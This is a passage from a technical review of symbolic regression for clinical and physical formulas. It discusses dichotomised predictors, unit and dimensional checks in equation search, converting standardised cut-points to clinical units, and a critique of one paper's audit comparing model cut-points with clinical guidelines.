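| Two groups, split at the "optimal" cut-point | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Splitting each variable in two lowered the c-index by about 0.1, which is a large drop on this scale. Most of the loss came from using only two groups, since five groups did nearly as well as a straight line. Choosing the cut-points from the data did not help. In the small samples, the "optimal" cut-points gave a c-index of 0.86 on the data used to choose them, but only 0.76 in Scotland. Logistic gates and Brush's splits also take their cut-points from the data, so their developers need to test them on new patients.

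Despite such results, the practice is common. *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression* cites a review of type 2 diabetes models in which 63% of studies divided at least some continuous measurements into categories.

The need to act does not by itself justify a cut-point inside the formula, because a decision threshold on a smooth model's output already gives every patient a yes or a no. Defenders of cut-points argue that actions are discrete, since a doctor either starts a drug or does not, and that nobody has time to consider a curve in an emergency. Critics partly agree. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* acknowledges that decisions require categories but says that statistical analysis does not. Wynants and colleagues agree that risk groups linked to recommended actions are useful in triage and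 emergencies, but they would form the groups from the model's output and leave its inputs continuous.

*Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study of a coronary care unit, offers a second defence of cut-points. It argues that continuous models can become unstable when few patients have the outcome, and that cut-points chosen in advance on clinical grounds are then a reasonable compromise. The hip fracture results weaken this argument, because straight-line models beat two-group models even in samples with only 25 fractures. But Collins and colleagues did not test cut-points from clinical guidelines, which have the advantage of not being fitted to the sample. *Type 2 Diabetes Prediction Model in China*, a review that generally favours continuous measurements, also accepts categories when well-established clinical thresholds exist or when staff need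 to sort patients quickly.

The objection is weaker for a formula that includes lactate both as a smooth term and inside a gate, because the smooth term keeps the information that the gate discards. In the simplified formulas that Deng and colleagues print for eICU and NHANES, every measurement appears only inside a hard gate, so the objection is stronger. Making those gates less steep would preserve more information, but the printed cut-points would then be a poorer guide to where the decision changes.

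Evidence that splits improve predictions is hard to interpret when the outcome is itself defined by cut-points. Without splits, Brush's AUPRC on the cardiac arrest task fell from 0.99 to 0.78. But Brush was learning to reproduce a points table that assigns patients to bands, so splits were bound to help. They might help much less, or not at all, in predicting an observed outcome such as death.

Some real relationships do change sharply, such as at the percolation threshold of a ceramic composite or the set pressure at which a relief valve opens. A gate or split can represent these changes directly, while a smooth formula would blur them. Medical treatment can also create a jump. If nurses start a drug whenever a patient's mean arterial pressure falls below 65 mmHg, patients at 64 may do better than patients at 66. A model could then learn a cut-point at 65 that reflects the hospital's protocol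 rather than a change in the body.

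## In what units are the equation and its cut-points?

Readers may want two different things from a formula's units. The first is dimensional consistency, which means that the formula combines its measurements sensibly and does not, for example, add a blood pressure to an age. The second is that each cut-point is given in the units on the monitor or laboratory report, such as mmHg or mg/dL. A formula can have either property without the other. When Deng and colleagues call their cut-points "unit-aware", they mean only that they convert the cut-points to physical units.

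### Which quantities a formula may combine

Boussif, Mahfoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning*, represent a unit as a list of seven exponents, one for each base unit of the international system. Most quantities in mechanics need only three of them, for metres, kilograms and seconds. Velocity, in metres per second, is (1, 0, −1). Pressure is (−1, 1, −2), and a pure number is (0, 0, 0). A program can then work out the dimension of a whole formula from the bottom of its tree upwards:

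| Operation | Condition | Exponents of the result |
|---|---|---|
| A + B or A − B | A and B have the same exponents | unchanged |
| A × B | none | add those of A and B |
| A ÷ B | none | subtract those of B from those of A |
| √A | none | halve those of A |
| log A, exp A or sin A | A is a pure number | all zero |

The pressure at depth h in a lake is p₀ + ρgh, where p₀ is the air pressure at the surface, ρ is the density of water and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Written as powers of length, mass and time, density is (−3, 1, 0) and g is (1, 0, −2), so their product is (−2, 1, −2). Multiplying by h, which is (1, 0, 0), gives (−1, 1, −2), which is a pressure, so the program can add it to p₀. If the search produces p₀ + ρh instead, the second term is (−2, 1, 0), a mass per unit area. The program can reject this formula without comparing it with any data.

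Units also matter inside logarithms, though less obviously. A blood pressure of 100 mmHg is 13.3 kPa, and the natural logarithms of these two numbers are 4.61 and 2.59. If a formula multiplies the logarithm by the patient's age, its prediction depends on which unit the hospital uses. The ratio of two pressures is the same number in either unit, so a formula can safely use the logarithm of that ratio.

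How strict these checks are depends on how the program treats constants. Boussif and colleagues treat every fitted constant as a pure number. A program that does this would reject the invented risk model used earlier, −6 + 0.8 × lactate + 0.05 × age, because it adds millimoles per litre to years. A statistician would read 0.05 as "0.05 per year" and 0.8 as "0.8 per mmol/L", which makes every term a pure number. But if each constant can be given any unit, almost any weighted sum passes. Dimensional checks are therefore powerful in physics, where constants such as g have known units, but much weaker for clinical risk scores, where most constants are fitted weights.

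Strict unit checks can also exclude useful formulas, as Gajera, Sotoudeh and colleagues (2026) warn in *DISCOVER*. Doctors who calculate chemotherapy doses often estimate a patient's body surface area, in square metres, as 0.007184 × weight^0.425 × height^0.725, with weight in kilograms and height in centimetres. The powers were fitted to measurements, and the formula's units balance only if the constant has a strange unit of its own. Some programs allow fractional powers only of numbers without units, so they could not find this formula.

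### Dimensionless groups

A dimensionless group is a combination of variables whose units cancel. The time t that a pendulum takes to swing back and forth might depend on its length L, its mass m and the acceleration due to gravity g. The only dimensionless group these four quantities can form is t²g/L, or some power of it. Mass cannot appear because none of the other quantities has units that include kilograms. If these are the only relevant quantities, t²g/L must be a constant, so t = C√(L/g) for some constant C.

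This is an application of the Buckingham Π theorem, by which a relationship among n quantities with k independent dimensions reduces to one among n − k dimensionless groups. The pendulum has four quantities and three dimensions, which leaves one group. Dimensional analysis does not determine the constant C, which is about 2π for small swings. For large swings, C depends on the angle, and because the angle is a pure number, that dependence has to be estimated from data.

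Medicine has dimensionless groups too. To diagnose obstructed airways, doctors divide the volume of air a patient can blow out in one second by the total volume the patient can blow out. A widely used cut-point for this ratio is 0.70, whether the volumes are measured in litres or pints.

### How programs use the rules to search faster

Programs apply unit rules at different stages. The turbulence study *Interpretable data-driven turbulence modeling for separated flows using symbolic regression* (2024) uses the method Φ-SO, which works out the unit required at each position in a formula before choosing a symbol. In one example, a position requires length² ÷ time². The symbols p_a, ρ, g and h all have the wrong unit, so none of them can go there alone. The program has to choose an operation instead, such as multiplication, since g × h would fit if g is gravitational acceleration and h is a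 height.

Boussif and colleagues build formulas in the opposite order, writing the variables before the operations that combine them. Once the program has written a velocity and a time, it can multiply them to get a distance, but it cannot add them. They argue that this order makes the unit checks more efficient, because the units of an operation's inputs are already determined when the program chooses the operation.

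Bruneton (2025), in *Enhancing Symbolic Regression with Quality-Diversity and Physics-Inspired Constraints*, adds the rules to genetic programming. Every node carries its dimension, and two parents can exchange branches only if the branches have the same dimension. This excludes many formulas that lead nowhere, but also some that could lead to correct ones. In the earlier crossover example, one parent of Coulomb's law was (q₁ × q₂) + r. Bruneton's program could never include that parent, because the formula adds a squared charge to a length.

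Bruneton's program also uses the units to create new building blocks for its formulas. It finds variables with the same dimension and adds their ratios, sums of squares and squared distances to the list. These additions enlarge the search space but can make the right formula much shorter. For example, Newton's law of gravitation has nine variables when written with three coordinates for each body. The program adds 50 more, including the squared distance between the bodies, n. The law then becomes Gm₁m₂/n, which often appears among the random formulas at the start of the run.

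The program recovered 91.6% of 117 physics equations exactly, compared with about 70% for the best earlier method. Units don't account for all of the improvement. The program also keeps the best formula for each combination of length and numbers of constants, variables and functions, and Bruneton found that this alone was enough to beat the earlier methods. Units make part of the benchmark very easy, since dimensional analysis by itself solves 26 of the 117 equations. The added distances also suit this benchmark, which contains several distance formulas, but they wouldn't apply to a table of blood tests, which has no coordinates.

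Baig and Gillani (2026), in *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations*, present SymLang, a program that combines dimensional rules with rules about symmetry, such as whether reversing the sign of every input should reverse the sign of the output. Across 133 systems, these rules eliminated an average of 71.3% of candidate formulas before the program fitted any constants. The saving is useful but modest, because allowing one more node in a formula can more than cancel it by increasing the number of candidates.

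With 10% noise in the data, SymLang recovered the exact form of 83.7% of the systems, 22.4 percentage points more than the next best method. SymLang combines its unit rules with a language model trained to propose equations and a score based on description length, so this lead does not show how much the unit rules contributed.

The same difficulty applies to the best result so far. In *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) recovered all 120 equations in their version of the Feynman benchmark from noiseless data. Their program uses units to discard candidate equations at both stages, but its main tool is a neural network whose derivatives show how to split a problem into simpler parts. Gajera and colleagues' DISCOVER also tracks units and discards invalid formulas early, but they report no figure for how much this helps.

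### Turning a cut-point back into mmHg

The second demand needs much less machinery. If a program has standardised a variable, its cut-point b_z converts to physical units by

b_raw = mean + SD × b_z,

where SD is the standard deviation. Both the mean and the SD must come from the training data. Suppose that systolic blood pressure had a mean of 122 mmHg and an SD of 18 mmHg in the training data, and that a gate has a cut-point of 0.5. In physical units, the cut-point is 122 + 18 × 0.5 = 131 mmHg.

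Suppose a second hospital adopts the model, and its patients have a mean of 130 mmHg and an SD of 20. An analyst who converts the cut-point with these local figures gets 140 mmHg, which is wrong. The model still standardises every reading with the original figures, so a patient at 135 mmHg has a value of (135 − 122)/18 = 0.72. That is above 0.5, so the gate is more on than off, although the analyst's figure of 140 implies the opposite. Using only the training data also keeps information about the test patients out of the model, which is a reason Deng and colleagues give for doing so.

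The gate's steepness also needs converting. A steepness of 3.6 per standard deviation becomes 3.6/18 = 0.2 per mmHg, so the gate rises from 10% to 90% over about 22 mmHg, from 120 to 142. This gate is better described as a gradual rise over that range than as a switch at 131 mmHg.

The conversion has to reverse every step the developer took. If the developer took the logarithm of a measurement before standardising it, the conversion has to undo the standardisation and then the logarithm. Confusion over such steps may explain the doubtful units of a triglyceride cut-point in Deng and colleagues' results.

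Some cut-points have no physical unit. In Deng and colleagues' models of the US health survey, sex has a cut-point of 0.27 in standardised values. Sex has only two codes in these data, so any cut-point between them separates the same two groups and the exact value doesn't matter. When a gate applies to an expression, Deng and colleagues standardise the expression's output and then convert the cut-point in the same way. This works for an expression such as systolic minus diastolic pressure, which is in mmHg. But if the expression subtracts a standardised lactate from a standardised age, its cut-point is in neither years nor mmol/L.

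### One cut-point, two laboratory units

A cut-point in physical units can still be in units its reader doesn't use. Deng and colleagues report a median cut-point of 1.71 mg/dL for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Many laboratories outside the United States report creatinine in micromoles per litre. One mole of creatinine weighs about 113 grams, so 1 mg/dL (10 mg per litre) equals 88.4 µmol/L, and the cut-point is about 151 µmol/L.

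If staff enter a normal creatinine result of 80 µmol/L into a formula that expects mg/dL, the value will be almost 50 times the cut-point. A developer can reduce this risk by printing the unit beside every input and rejecting impossible values.

The choice of laboratory unit can change whether a formula is dimensionally consistent. Milligrams measure mass, while millimoles measure amount of substance, which is a separate dimension. A program that strictly enforces dimensional consistency would therefore reject the sum of lactate in mmol/L and creatinine in mg/dL, but accept it if the creatinine were converted to mmol/L, even though the blood is the same. The check excludes some meaningless sums, but not all of them.

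### Why standardised formulas always pass

Standardising a variable removes its dimension. In (pressure − 80 mmHg)/15 mmHg, the units cancel and leave a pure number. Once age, lactate and every other variable are standardised too, a program can add any variable to any other, or take the logarithm or sine of any of them, without breaking a rule in the table above.

SymLang shows one way round this. Baig and Gillani also divide each variable by a typical value from the data, which leaves a pure number. A unit check on these numbers would accept any combination of them, so the program needs a separate record of the original units. Their pseudocode appears to pass one to the part that builds the rules.

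Deng and colleagues search entirely in standardised values and keep no such record. Their typed search does not distinguish pressures from ages, so it can produce a formula that gives every cut-point in familiar units but still adds a pressure to an age. They suggest adding physical dimensions to the types in future work.

### Checking the printed intensive-care equation

Deng and colleagues print one intensive-care equation with its gate's numbers, which makes it possible to check the conversion. The predicted risk score is

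β₀ + β₁ × vasopressor use + β₂ × σ(3.83 × (lactate + 0.03)),

with vasopressor use and lactate in standardised values. They state that the lactate cut-point of −0.03 corresponds to about 4.7 mmol/L, which they describe as an extreme, "shock-level" value.

A standardised value of −0.03 is almost exactly the training mean. If it equals 4.7 mmol/L, the average patient in the training data had a lactate of about 4.7. Deng and colleagues do not print the mean or the SD, but other figures in the paper allow a rough check. In a separate test of lactate on its own, 61% of the intensive-care patients were high-risk. A cut-point of 4.7 mmol/L had a sensitivity of 18% and a specificity of 98%, so it flagged 18% of the high-risk patients and 2% of the others. The share of all patients above 4.7 is therefore

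0.61 × 0.18 + 0.39 × 0.02 = 0.12.

By the same calculation, about 54% of patients are above the 2.0 mmol/L cut-point, which has a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 82%.

These shares are very hard to reconcile with a mean of 4.7. Even if every patient below 2.0 had a lactate of exactly 2.0, and everyone between 2.0 and 4.7 had exactly 4.7, the remaining 12% would need to average about 15 mmol/L to raise the overall mean to 4.7. Values that high are rare even in intensive care. Unless the patients in this test differed greatly from those in the training data, the true mean was probably much lower. If it was 3 mmol/L, for example, the gate's cut-point would be just under 3, which is raised but not extreme.

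The figure of 4.7 probably comes from a group of models rather than from the equation beside it. Deng and colleagues found a gate on lactate in 52 of their 100 best intensive-care models, with a median cut-point of 4.72 mmol/L. According to a note to their table of simplified equations, the cut-points in the table are medians of this kind. Yet the supplement presents 4.7 as the result of converting −0.03 with the mean and SD.

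Without the SD, readers also cannot convert the gate's width, about 1.15 standard deviations, to mmol/L. If the SD were 2 mmol/L, the width would be 2.3 mmol/L. With a cut-point of 2.9, the gate would rise between about 1.8 and 4.1 mmol/L, a range that runs from a normal result to a seriously raised one.

Whatever the mean and SD of lactate were, using them to convert the cut-point of the gate with a steepness of 3.83 would be a mistake. In the program's raw output, that gate depends on vasopressor use, not lactate.

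Lactate does appear in the raw output, but outside the gates. The formula twice takes the square root of the patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale minus the patient's lactate. The scale rates consciousness from 3 to 15 and has no units, while lactate is a concentration, so a program that tracked the original units would reject the subtraction. Standardising the values removes the units, so the program would then accept it. But the formula then compares how many standard deviations the patient's consciousness score and lactate each are from average, and it is hard to see what a doctor could learn from the difference.

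The equation in the main paper omits the coma score. Deng and colleagues write that their software accepts a simplified formula only if its output matches the raw formula's to within a billionth for every patient. The printed equation could not pass that test, because it gives the same prediction for any two patients with the same lactate and vasopressor use, while the raw formula generally gives different predictions if their coma scores differ.

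## Does the model agree with clinical guidelines, and what would agreement show?

Once a cut-point is in mmHg or mg/dL, anyone can compare it with a guideline value. Deng and colleagues did this, in what they call an audit, for their models of MIMIC-IV, eICU and the US health survey NHANES. About half the cut-points were within 20% of the guideline value. This result means less than it seems to, mainly because the models were predicting scores that the researchers had computed from the same measurements.

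### The audit

For each variable, they collected the hard gates on it in their 100 best formulas, converted the cut-points to physical units and took the median. They then calculated

deviation = |cut-point − guideline value| ÷ |guideline value|.

A deviation of 10% or less counts as green, one of up to 20% as yellow, and anything larger as red. Of the 13 cut-points from the three datasets, four were green, three yellow and six red. These are the main pairs:

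| Data | Measurement | Model's cut-point | Guideline value | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | Mean arterial pressure, mmHg | 69.95 | 65 | 8% |
| MIMIC-IV | Lactate, mmol/L | 4.72 | 2.0 | 136% |
| eICU | Lactate, mmol/L | 2.52 | 2.0 | 26% |
| eICU | Oxygen saturation, % | 76 | 92 | 17% |
| eICU | Glasgow Coma Scale | about 13 | 8 | about 60% |
| NHANES | Systolic blood pressure, mmHg | 128.3 | 130 | 1% |
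| NHANES | HDL cholesterol, mg/dL | 39.65 | 40 | 1% |
| NHANES | Waist circumference, cm | 93.9 | 88 | 7% |
| NHANES | Fasting glucose, mg/dL | 85.5 | 100 | 15% |
| NHANES | Triglycerides, mg/dL | 29.9 | 150 | 80% |

Three more benchmarks, on fetal heart monitoring, heart disease and hydraulic machinery, bring the total to 21 cut-points. Eight of these are within 10% of the reference value and 12 are within 20%.

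Some of the medians come from very few formulas. Only 11 of the 100 MIMIC-IV formulas have a gate on arterial pressure, and the close match for HDL cholesterol comes from three gates. A median can also differ from the threshold in the formula that a hospital would use. In the best NHANES formula, the glucose gate is at about 99 mg/dL, almost exactly the guideline value, while the median across formulas is 85.5 mg/dL.

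Deng and colleagues reported much closer agreement in an earlier version of the paper, from October 2025, with five of seven cut-points within 10% of the guideline values and all seven within 20%. That version had no eICU data, and its MIMIC-IV cut-points were 1.89 mmol/L for lactate and 63.7 mmHg for arterial pressure. The waist cut-point was 93.94 cm in both versions, but the guideline value used for comparison changed from 94 cm to 88 cm, which raised the deviation from less than 0.1% to 7%.

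### Four cut-points as rules on their own

Deng and colleagues also tested four of the cut-points as stand-alone rules, each using one measurement to sort people into high and low risk. They compared each rule's sensitivity and specificity with those of the guideline value. They allow that a result may show that the cut-point confirms the guideline, has shifted to serve another purpose, or is degenerate, as when almost everyone is on the same side of it.

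Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It is 50% for a rule that flags everyone and for a rule that flags no one. By this measure, the guideline value did better than the model's cut-point for lactate, the coma scale and triglycerides, and worse only for waist circumference.

For lactate, the guideline value of 2.0 mmol/L had a much higher balanced accuracy than the model's cut-point in MIMIC-IV, where high risk was defined as a composite score of 5 or more. The guideline value reached about 80% (sensitivity 77%, specificity 82%), compared with 58% for the model's cut-point (sensitivity 18%, specificity 98%). Deng and colleagues interpret the model's cut-point as an alarm for extreme risk, not a screening threshold.

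Whether 4.72 would make a good alarm depends on the harm of each kind of mistake. About 61% of these patients were high-risk, so among 1,000 patients the two rules give:

| Lactate cut-point | High-risk patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 mmol/L | 140 | 70 |
| 4.72 mmol/L | 500 | 8 |

The higher cut-point avoids 62 false alarms but misses 360 more high-risk patients. It is better only if a false alarm does nearly six times as much harm as a missed patient, which seems unlikely for a shock alarm. However, an alarm for extreme cases should require a stricter test than a label that fits 61% of patients. If the aim is to find the sickest tenth, the researchers need to define high risk that way and recount the false alarms and missed patients.

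On the coma scale, lower scores are worse, and the guideline value of 8 marks severe impairment. The model's cut-point of about 13 flags many more patients, so it has higher sensitivity and lower specificity. Deng and colleagues interpret this as an early warning, which is sensible because nurses want to know about a drop in consciousness long before a patient is in a coma. But this is a poor test of an early warning, because high risk in eICU means a score of 8 or more, and the paper's accuracy figures imply that about nine in ten patients meet that definition.

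For waist circumference, the model's cut-point and the guideline's had similar balanced accuracies, which Deng and colleagues take as broad agreement. The model's cut-point is 6 cm higher, so it flags fewer people.

The triglyceride cut-point of 29.9 mg/dL is almost certainly a mistake. Triglycerides are fats in the blood, and very few adults have a level that low. A rule with that cut-point would flag nearly everyone, so its sensitivity would be close to 100% and its specificity close to zero. The paper's table of cut-points describes the value as log-scaled, but that doesn't explain it, because the natural logarithm of 150 is only 5.0. The supplement nevertheless calls this cut-point "somewhat lower" than the guideline's and well suited to screening. In the October 2025 version, the best formula's triglyceride gate was at about 200 mg/dL.

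### Labels made from the same measurements

The intensive-care models predict a composite risk score and the survey models predict a metabolic score, rather than death or any other event. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they built the scores from the same variables that the models take as inputs.

When a researcher builds a label from a guideline's thresholds, a model fitted to that label can match the guideline just by recovering those thresholds. Suppose the researcher gives each person one point for a systolic pressure of at least 130 mmHg, one for a fasting glucose of at least 100 mg/dL, and one for an HDL below 40 mg/dL. The score jumps at these values, so a search with gates will find cut-points close to 130, 100 and 40 if it has enough data. If the researcher changes the first rule to 150 mmHg and runs the search again, the gate will move to 150, although nobody's blood pressure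 or health has changed.

A reader needs the rule for each score to judge how far this explains the audit, but the October 2025 version gives neither rule. The scores are calculated in preprocessing scripts in the project's code repository. The results give some clues. Deng and colleagues also fitted an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a fitted curve for each variable. Its AUROC was 0.998 in MIMIC-IV, 1.000 in eICU and 0.996 in NHANES. Doctors cannot rank patients by their risk of dying nearly this accurately, but a program can easily rank them this well by a score that is simple arithmetic on its inputs.

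The overlap can arise from shared measurements, as with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a common intensive-care score of how badly a patient's organs are failing. *Balancing utility and cost in dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) lists mean arterial pressure, vasopressor dose, the coma scale and creatinine among SOFA's measurements. The intensive-care formulas of Deng and colleagues have gates on all four.

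SOFA also has its own cut-points. It gives the first circulation point when mean arterial pressure falls below 70 mmHg, and it raises the consciousness score from one to two when the coma score drops from 13 to 12. The arterial-pressure gates in MIMIC-IV have a median of 69.95 mmHg, and the middle half of them lie between 69.08 and 69.98. The coma-scale gate is at about 13. If the composite score borrows these rules from SOFA, the gates have recovered them, and the pressure gates match SOFA's 70 mmHg cut-point rather than the guideline's 65 mmHg. This is conjecture, but anyone with the scoring script could check it.

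The metabolic score is harder to explain. Deng and colleagues treat a score of 2 or more as high risk and call this the metabolic-syndrome convention. Metabolic syndrome is a cluster of risk factors for heart disease and diabetes, usually defined as having at least three of five: a large waist, high blood pressure, high glucose, high triglycerides and low HDL. Roughly a third of American adults meet this definition. But one of the paper's models flagged almost nobody as high-risk and was right about 97% of participants, so only about 3% can have scored 2 or more. The score is therefore unlikely to be a simple count of the five criteria. If it has no step at 130 mmHg, the model's blood pressure cut-point did not come from the label, and its agreement with the guidelines needs another explanation.

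Even if the model matched a composite score perfectly, that would not show what happens to patients. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) examines patients at three sites who have the same score but different prospects.

Researchers could test for circularity by moving a cut-point in the scoring rule and checking whether the gate moves with it, or by removing from the inputs every measurement that the score uses. The best option would be to predict an observed event, such as death. The *YHD-HOSP dataset* (2026), for example, comes from a study of bicarbonate thresholds and death in critically ill patients, which used MIMIC-IV, eICU and records from a Chinese hospital. A cut-point for death can still be wrong, but it isn't part of how the outcome is defined.

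### What a percentage deviation measures

Percentage deviation makes some disagreements look small. The model's value for oxygen saturation, 76%, is a medical emergency, but the audit colours it yellow because it is only 17% below the guideline value of 92%. If the audit compared shortfalls from full saturation instead, the deviation would be 200%, because the model's value is 24 points short and the guideline's is 8.

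The problem is even clearer with temperature. Suppose a model's cut-point for fever were 35 °C and the guideline value were 38.5 °C. The model would classify a dangerously cold patient as feverish, but the deviation is only 9%, which is rated green. The same deviation is 6% in Fahrenheit and about 1% in kelvin, because the percentage depends on where the scale puts its zero, which has no medical significance. The coma scale has a similar defect because its lowest score is 3.

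The percentage difference between a cut-point and its reference value can't be calculated when the reference is zero, because that would mean dividing by zero. Deng and colleagues mention a reference of 0 for fetal movements in one benchmark and call it poorly calibrated.

The test is also much easier to pass for some measurements than for others. For blood pressure, any cut-point from 104 to 156 mmHg passes because it is within 20% of 130. If pressures follow a bell curve with a mean of 122 and a standard deviation of 18, the invented figures used earlier, a program that used a randomly chosen person's reading as the cut-point would pass about 81% of the time. It would be within 10% about half the time. For oxygen saturation, any cut-point from 74% to 100% passes. For lactate, the cut-point has to be between 1.6 and 2.4 mmol/L, so 2.52 fails although it is only about 0.5 mmol/L too high.

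This may explain part of the agreement in NHANES. When risk rises smoothly with a measurement, a single step fits best near the middle of the data. A gate at the average pressure of 122 mmHg would be 6% below the guideline value and count as green, even if the model had learned nothing about hypertension. To show that 7 out of 13 is better than chance, Deng and colleagues would need to compare their results with randomly placed cut-points.

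A more useful measure is the share of patients classified differently by the two cut-points, which doesn't depend on the unit. In MIMIC-IV, about 54% of patients have a lactate above 2.0 mmol/L and 12% have one above 4.72, so about 42% fall between the two cut-points. For mean arterial pressure, with the invented mean of 80 mmHg and standard deviation of 15, only about 9% would fall between 65 and 70.

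Both measures compare only the position of the cut-point. A gate at exactly 65 mmHg passes the audit even if the formula gives it the wrong sign, so that predicted risk rises when blood pressure recovers. It also passes if it is very gradual or has almost no effect on the output. An auditor should also check the gate's sign, its steepness and the size of its effect.

### Which guideline value?

The audit gives each measurement one reference value per dataset, but guidelines often give several. For example, Deng and colleagues attribute a waist value of 88 cm to the International Diabetes Federation, but this is the limit for women in the American ATP III criteria, which set 102 cm for men. The federation's limits for people of European origin are 80 cm for women and 94 cm for men.

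The model's cut-point of 93.94 cm is within 20% of all four limits and within 10% of three, so the audit can't show which limit it supports. The cut-point is also the same for men and women, so it can't match either set of criteria. Under the American limits, a woman with a waist of 90 cm has central obesity and a man with a waist of 98 cm does not, but the model's gate would place the woman below the cut-point and the man above it. The formulas often include a gate for sex, but this only adds a fixed amount to the score of everyone of one sex and doesn't change the waist cut-point.

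HDL cholesterol has the same problem. The usual lower limit is 40 mg/dL for men and 50 for women. A cut-point of 39.65 is 1% below the men's limit and 21% below the women's, so the audit would colour it green for men and red for women. Two of the four green results in the health data therefore depend on using a single value for both sexes.

Reference values also vary between datasets. For systolic blood pressure, Deng and colleagues use 130 mmHg in NHANES and about 140 in the heart disease data. For creatinine, they use 1.2 mg/dL in one intensive-care database and 1.5 in the other. The MIMIC-IV creatinine cut-point of 1.71 is 43% above 1.2 but only 14% above 1.5, so whether it counts as agreeing with the reference depends on which value is used.

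For lactate, *Prediction of Blood Lactate Values in Critically Ill Patients* (2021) divides patients into normal (below 2 mmol/L), mild (2 to 4) and severe (above 4). If the reference were 4 instead of 2, the cut-point of 4.72 would be 18% too high and would change from red to yellow. A reference of 4 would suit the cut-point's description as an alarm for extreme cases. But an analyst who picks the reference after seeing the cut-point can nearly always find a close one, so the analyst has to pick the reference before seeing the cut-point.

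Guideline values also have different uses. A mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg is a treatment target. A fasting glucose of 100 mg/dL marks the start of an abnormal range, and 126 mg/dL is a threshold for diagnosing diabetes. An oxygen saturation of 92% is an alarm setting for the current reading, while the model's variable, "spo2_min", appears to be the patient's lowest reading over some period. A patient's lowest reading is usually well below a typical one, so some of the gap between 76% and 92% may come from comparing different quantities.

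### What the audit can catch

Deng and colleagues describe agreement with a guideline as a sanity check. In the October 2025 version of their paper, they write that the thresholds are "not intended for clinical use without prospective validation".

The audit works quite well as a sanity check. It exposed a triglyceride cut-point that nobody should use and a saturation cut-point of 76% that a doctor would question. A measure of overall accuracy might have missed both. The audit is better at finding bad cut-points than at confirming good ones, because a good match has several uninteresting explanations.

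But this check is useful only if the people running it accept that a cut-point can fail. The supplement to the paper describes yellow and red results either as "intentionally conservative or extreme-risk gates" or as a sign that the guideline value depends on context. The search keeps the cut-points that reduce its error, so none of them is intentionally conservative. If deviations in either direction can be explained favourably, almost any cut-point can look reasonable.

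Some of the explanations are also mistaken. In the October 2025 version, Deng and colleagues compare a respiratory-rate cut-point of 27 breaths a minute with a guideline value of 24 and call the model's value more sensitive. A cut-point of 27 flags fewer patients than one of 24, so it is less sensitive. The supplement says an eICU gate near 80 beats a minute detects moderate tachycardia, an abnormally fast heart rate, but 80 is normal.

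### Explaining a disagreement

Before explaining why a model's cut-point differs from the guideline's, an analyst should check that the model's value fits the data better. The analyst can fix the gate at the guideline value, refit the rest of the formula and compare the two versions on new patients. If the error hardly changes, the data are compatible with both values and there is little to explain. The fitting method of Deng and colleagues already calculates the error at 25 candidate cut-points for each gate. Publishing those errors would show whether the chosen value was clearly the best or one of many that did about equally well.

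Even if another value fits the data better, the model may still be wrong. The analyst can check for conversion errors and then, without using the formula, plot how often the outcome occurs in narrow bands of the measurement. If there is a real step at 4.72 mmol/L, the plot should show the outcome rate jump between patients just below and just above that value. If the rate rises steadily, the gate only approximates a slope, and its exact position means little.

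A difference in purpose can reasonably explain why a model's cut-point differs from the guideline value, if someone states the purpose in advance. A hospital that wants an early warning can say how many false alarms it will accept for each extra patient it catches, then check whether the model's cut-point does better than the guideline value on those terms. The lactate cut-point fails this test unless false alarms are much worse than missed patients.

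The guideline may also be out of date. Finding a similar cut-point in several recent groups of patients, with an observed event as the outcome, would be evidence of this, but not enough to change a treatment target. Suppose patients with a mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg die more often than those above it. Raising everyone to 70 might still do no good, because the drugs that raise blood pressure have harms and the low pressure may be a sign of the illness that kills the patient. Doctors would need a trial that assigns patients to different targets.

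Treatment can also move a cut-point. A protocol that starts vasopressors below 65 mmHg can create a jump at 65 in the data. If the drugs work, a model trained on the hospital's records could also place the rise in risk at a much lower pressure. A hospital that followed the model might then delay the treatment that made patients below 65 look safe. The asthma rule in the pneumonia research had the same flaw. Vasopressor use and mechanical ventilation are inputs to the intensive-care models, so the formulas already include doctors' responses to the guideline.

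Researchers can test whether a model's cut-point reflects what staff do by comparing hospitals that start treatment at different pressures. If the cut-point is lower wherever treatment starts earlier, it probably does. They can also restrict the inputs to measurements from before treatment began, although the outcome will still reflect the care that followed. Comparing hospitals is also useful when a model agrees with the guideline, because the protocol may have produced the match.

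## What does an engineer need to know beyond the equation?

The short equations engineers use every day may be understandable for reasons other than their length. Rowan and Doostan argue that researchers in symbolic regression often mistake brevity for interpretability. In their view, a scientist can interpret an equation only by connecting it to known physical principles.

Their first example is a beam fixed at one end, with a force F pushing on the other. Suppose a search finds that the free end moves by

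u = λ₁F − λ₂F²,

where both constants are positive. An engineer will recognise λ₁F as ordinary elastic bending, in which doubling the force doubles the movement, and −λ₂F² as the stiffening that occurs when a beam bends a long way. But the engineer must already know about both effects to recognise them. If u were a student's test score and F the hours spent studying, the same equation would give no clue to what its terms meant.

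The equation also fails at large forces. Its slope, λ₁ − 2λ₂F, reaches zero at F = λ₁/(2λ₂), and beyond that point the equation predicts that a larger force bends the beam less. With invented values of λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 0.05 (F in kilonewtons, u in millimetres), the predicted movement of the end is 20 mm under 20 kN, 15 mm under 30 kN and zero under 40 kN. Rowan and Doostan accept that an engineer would see this and distrust the equation at large forces, which would be harder with a neural network, but the engineer would distrust it because they know how beams behave.

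Their second example describes how the concentration c of a substance changes over time along a line:

∂c/∂t = −λ₁ ∂c/∂x + λ₂ ∂²c/∂x² + λ₃c − λ₄|∂c/∂x|c

The first three terms on the right are familiar. A current carries the substance along, diffusion spreads it out, and a reaction produces more of it. The last term is just as short, but nobody knows what process it represents. Rowan and Doostan would not call this equation interpretable even if it predicted new data well.

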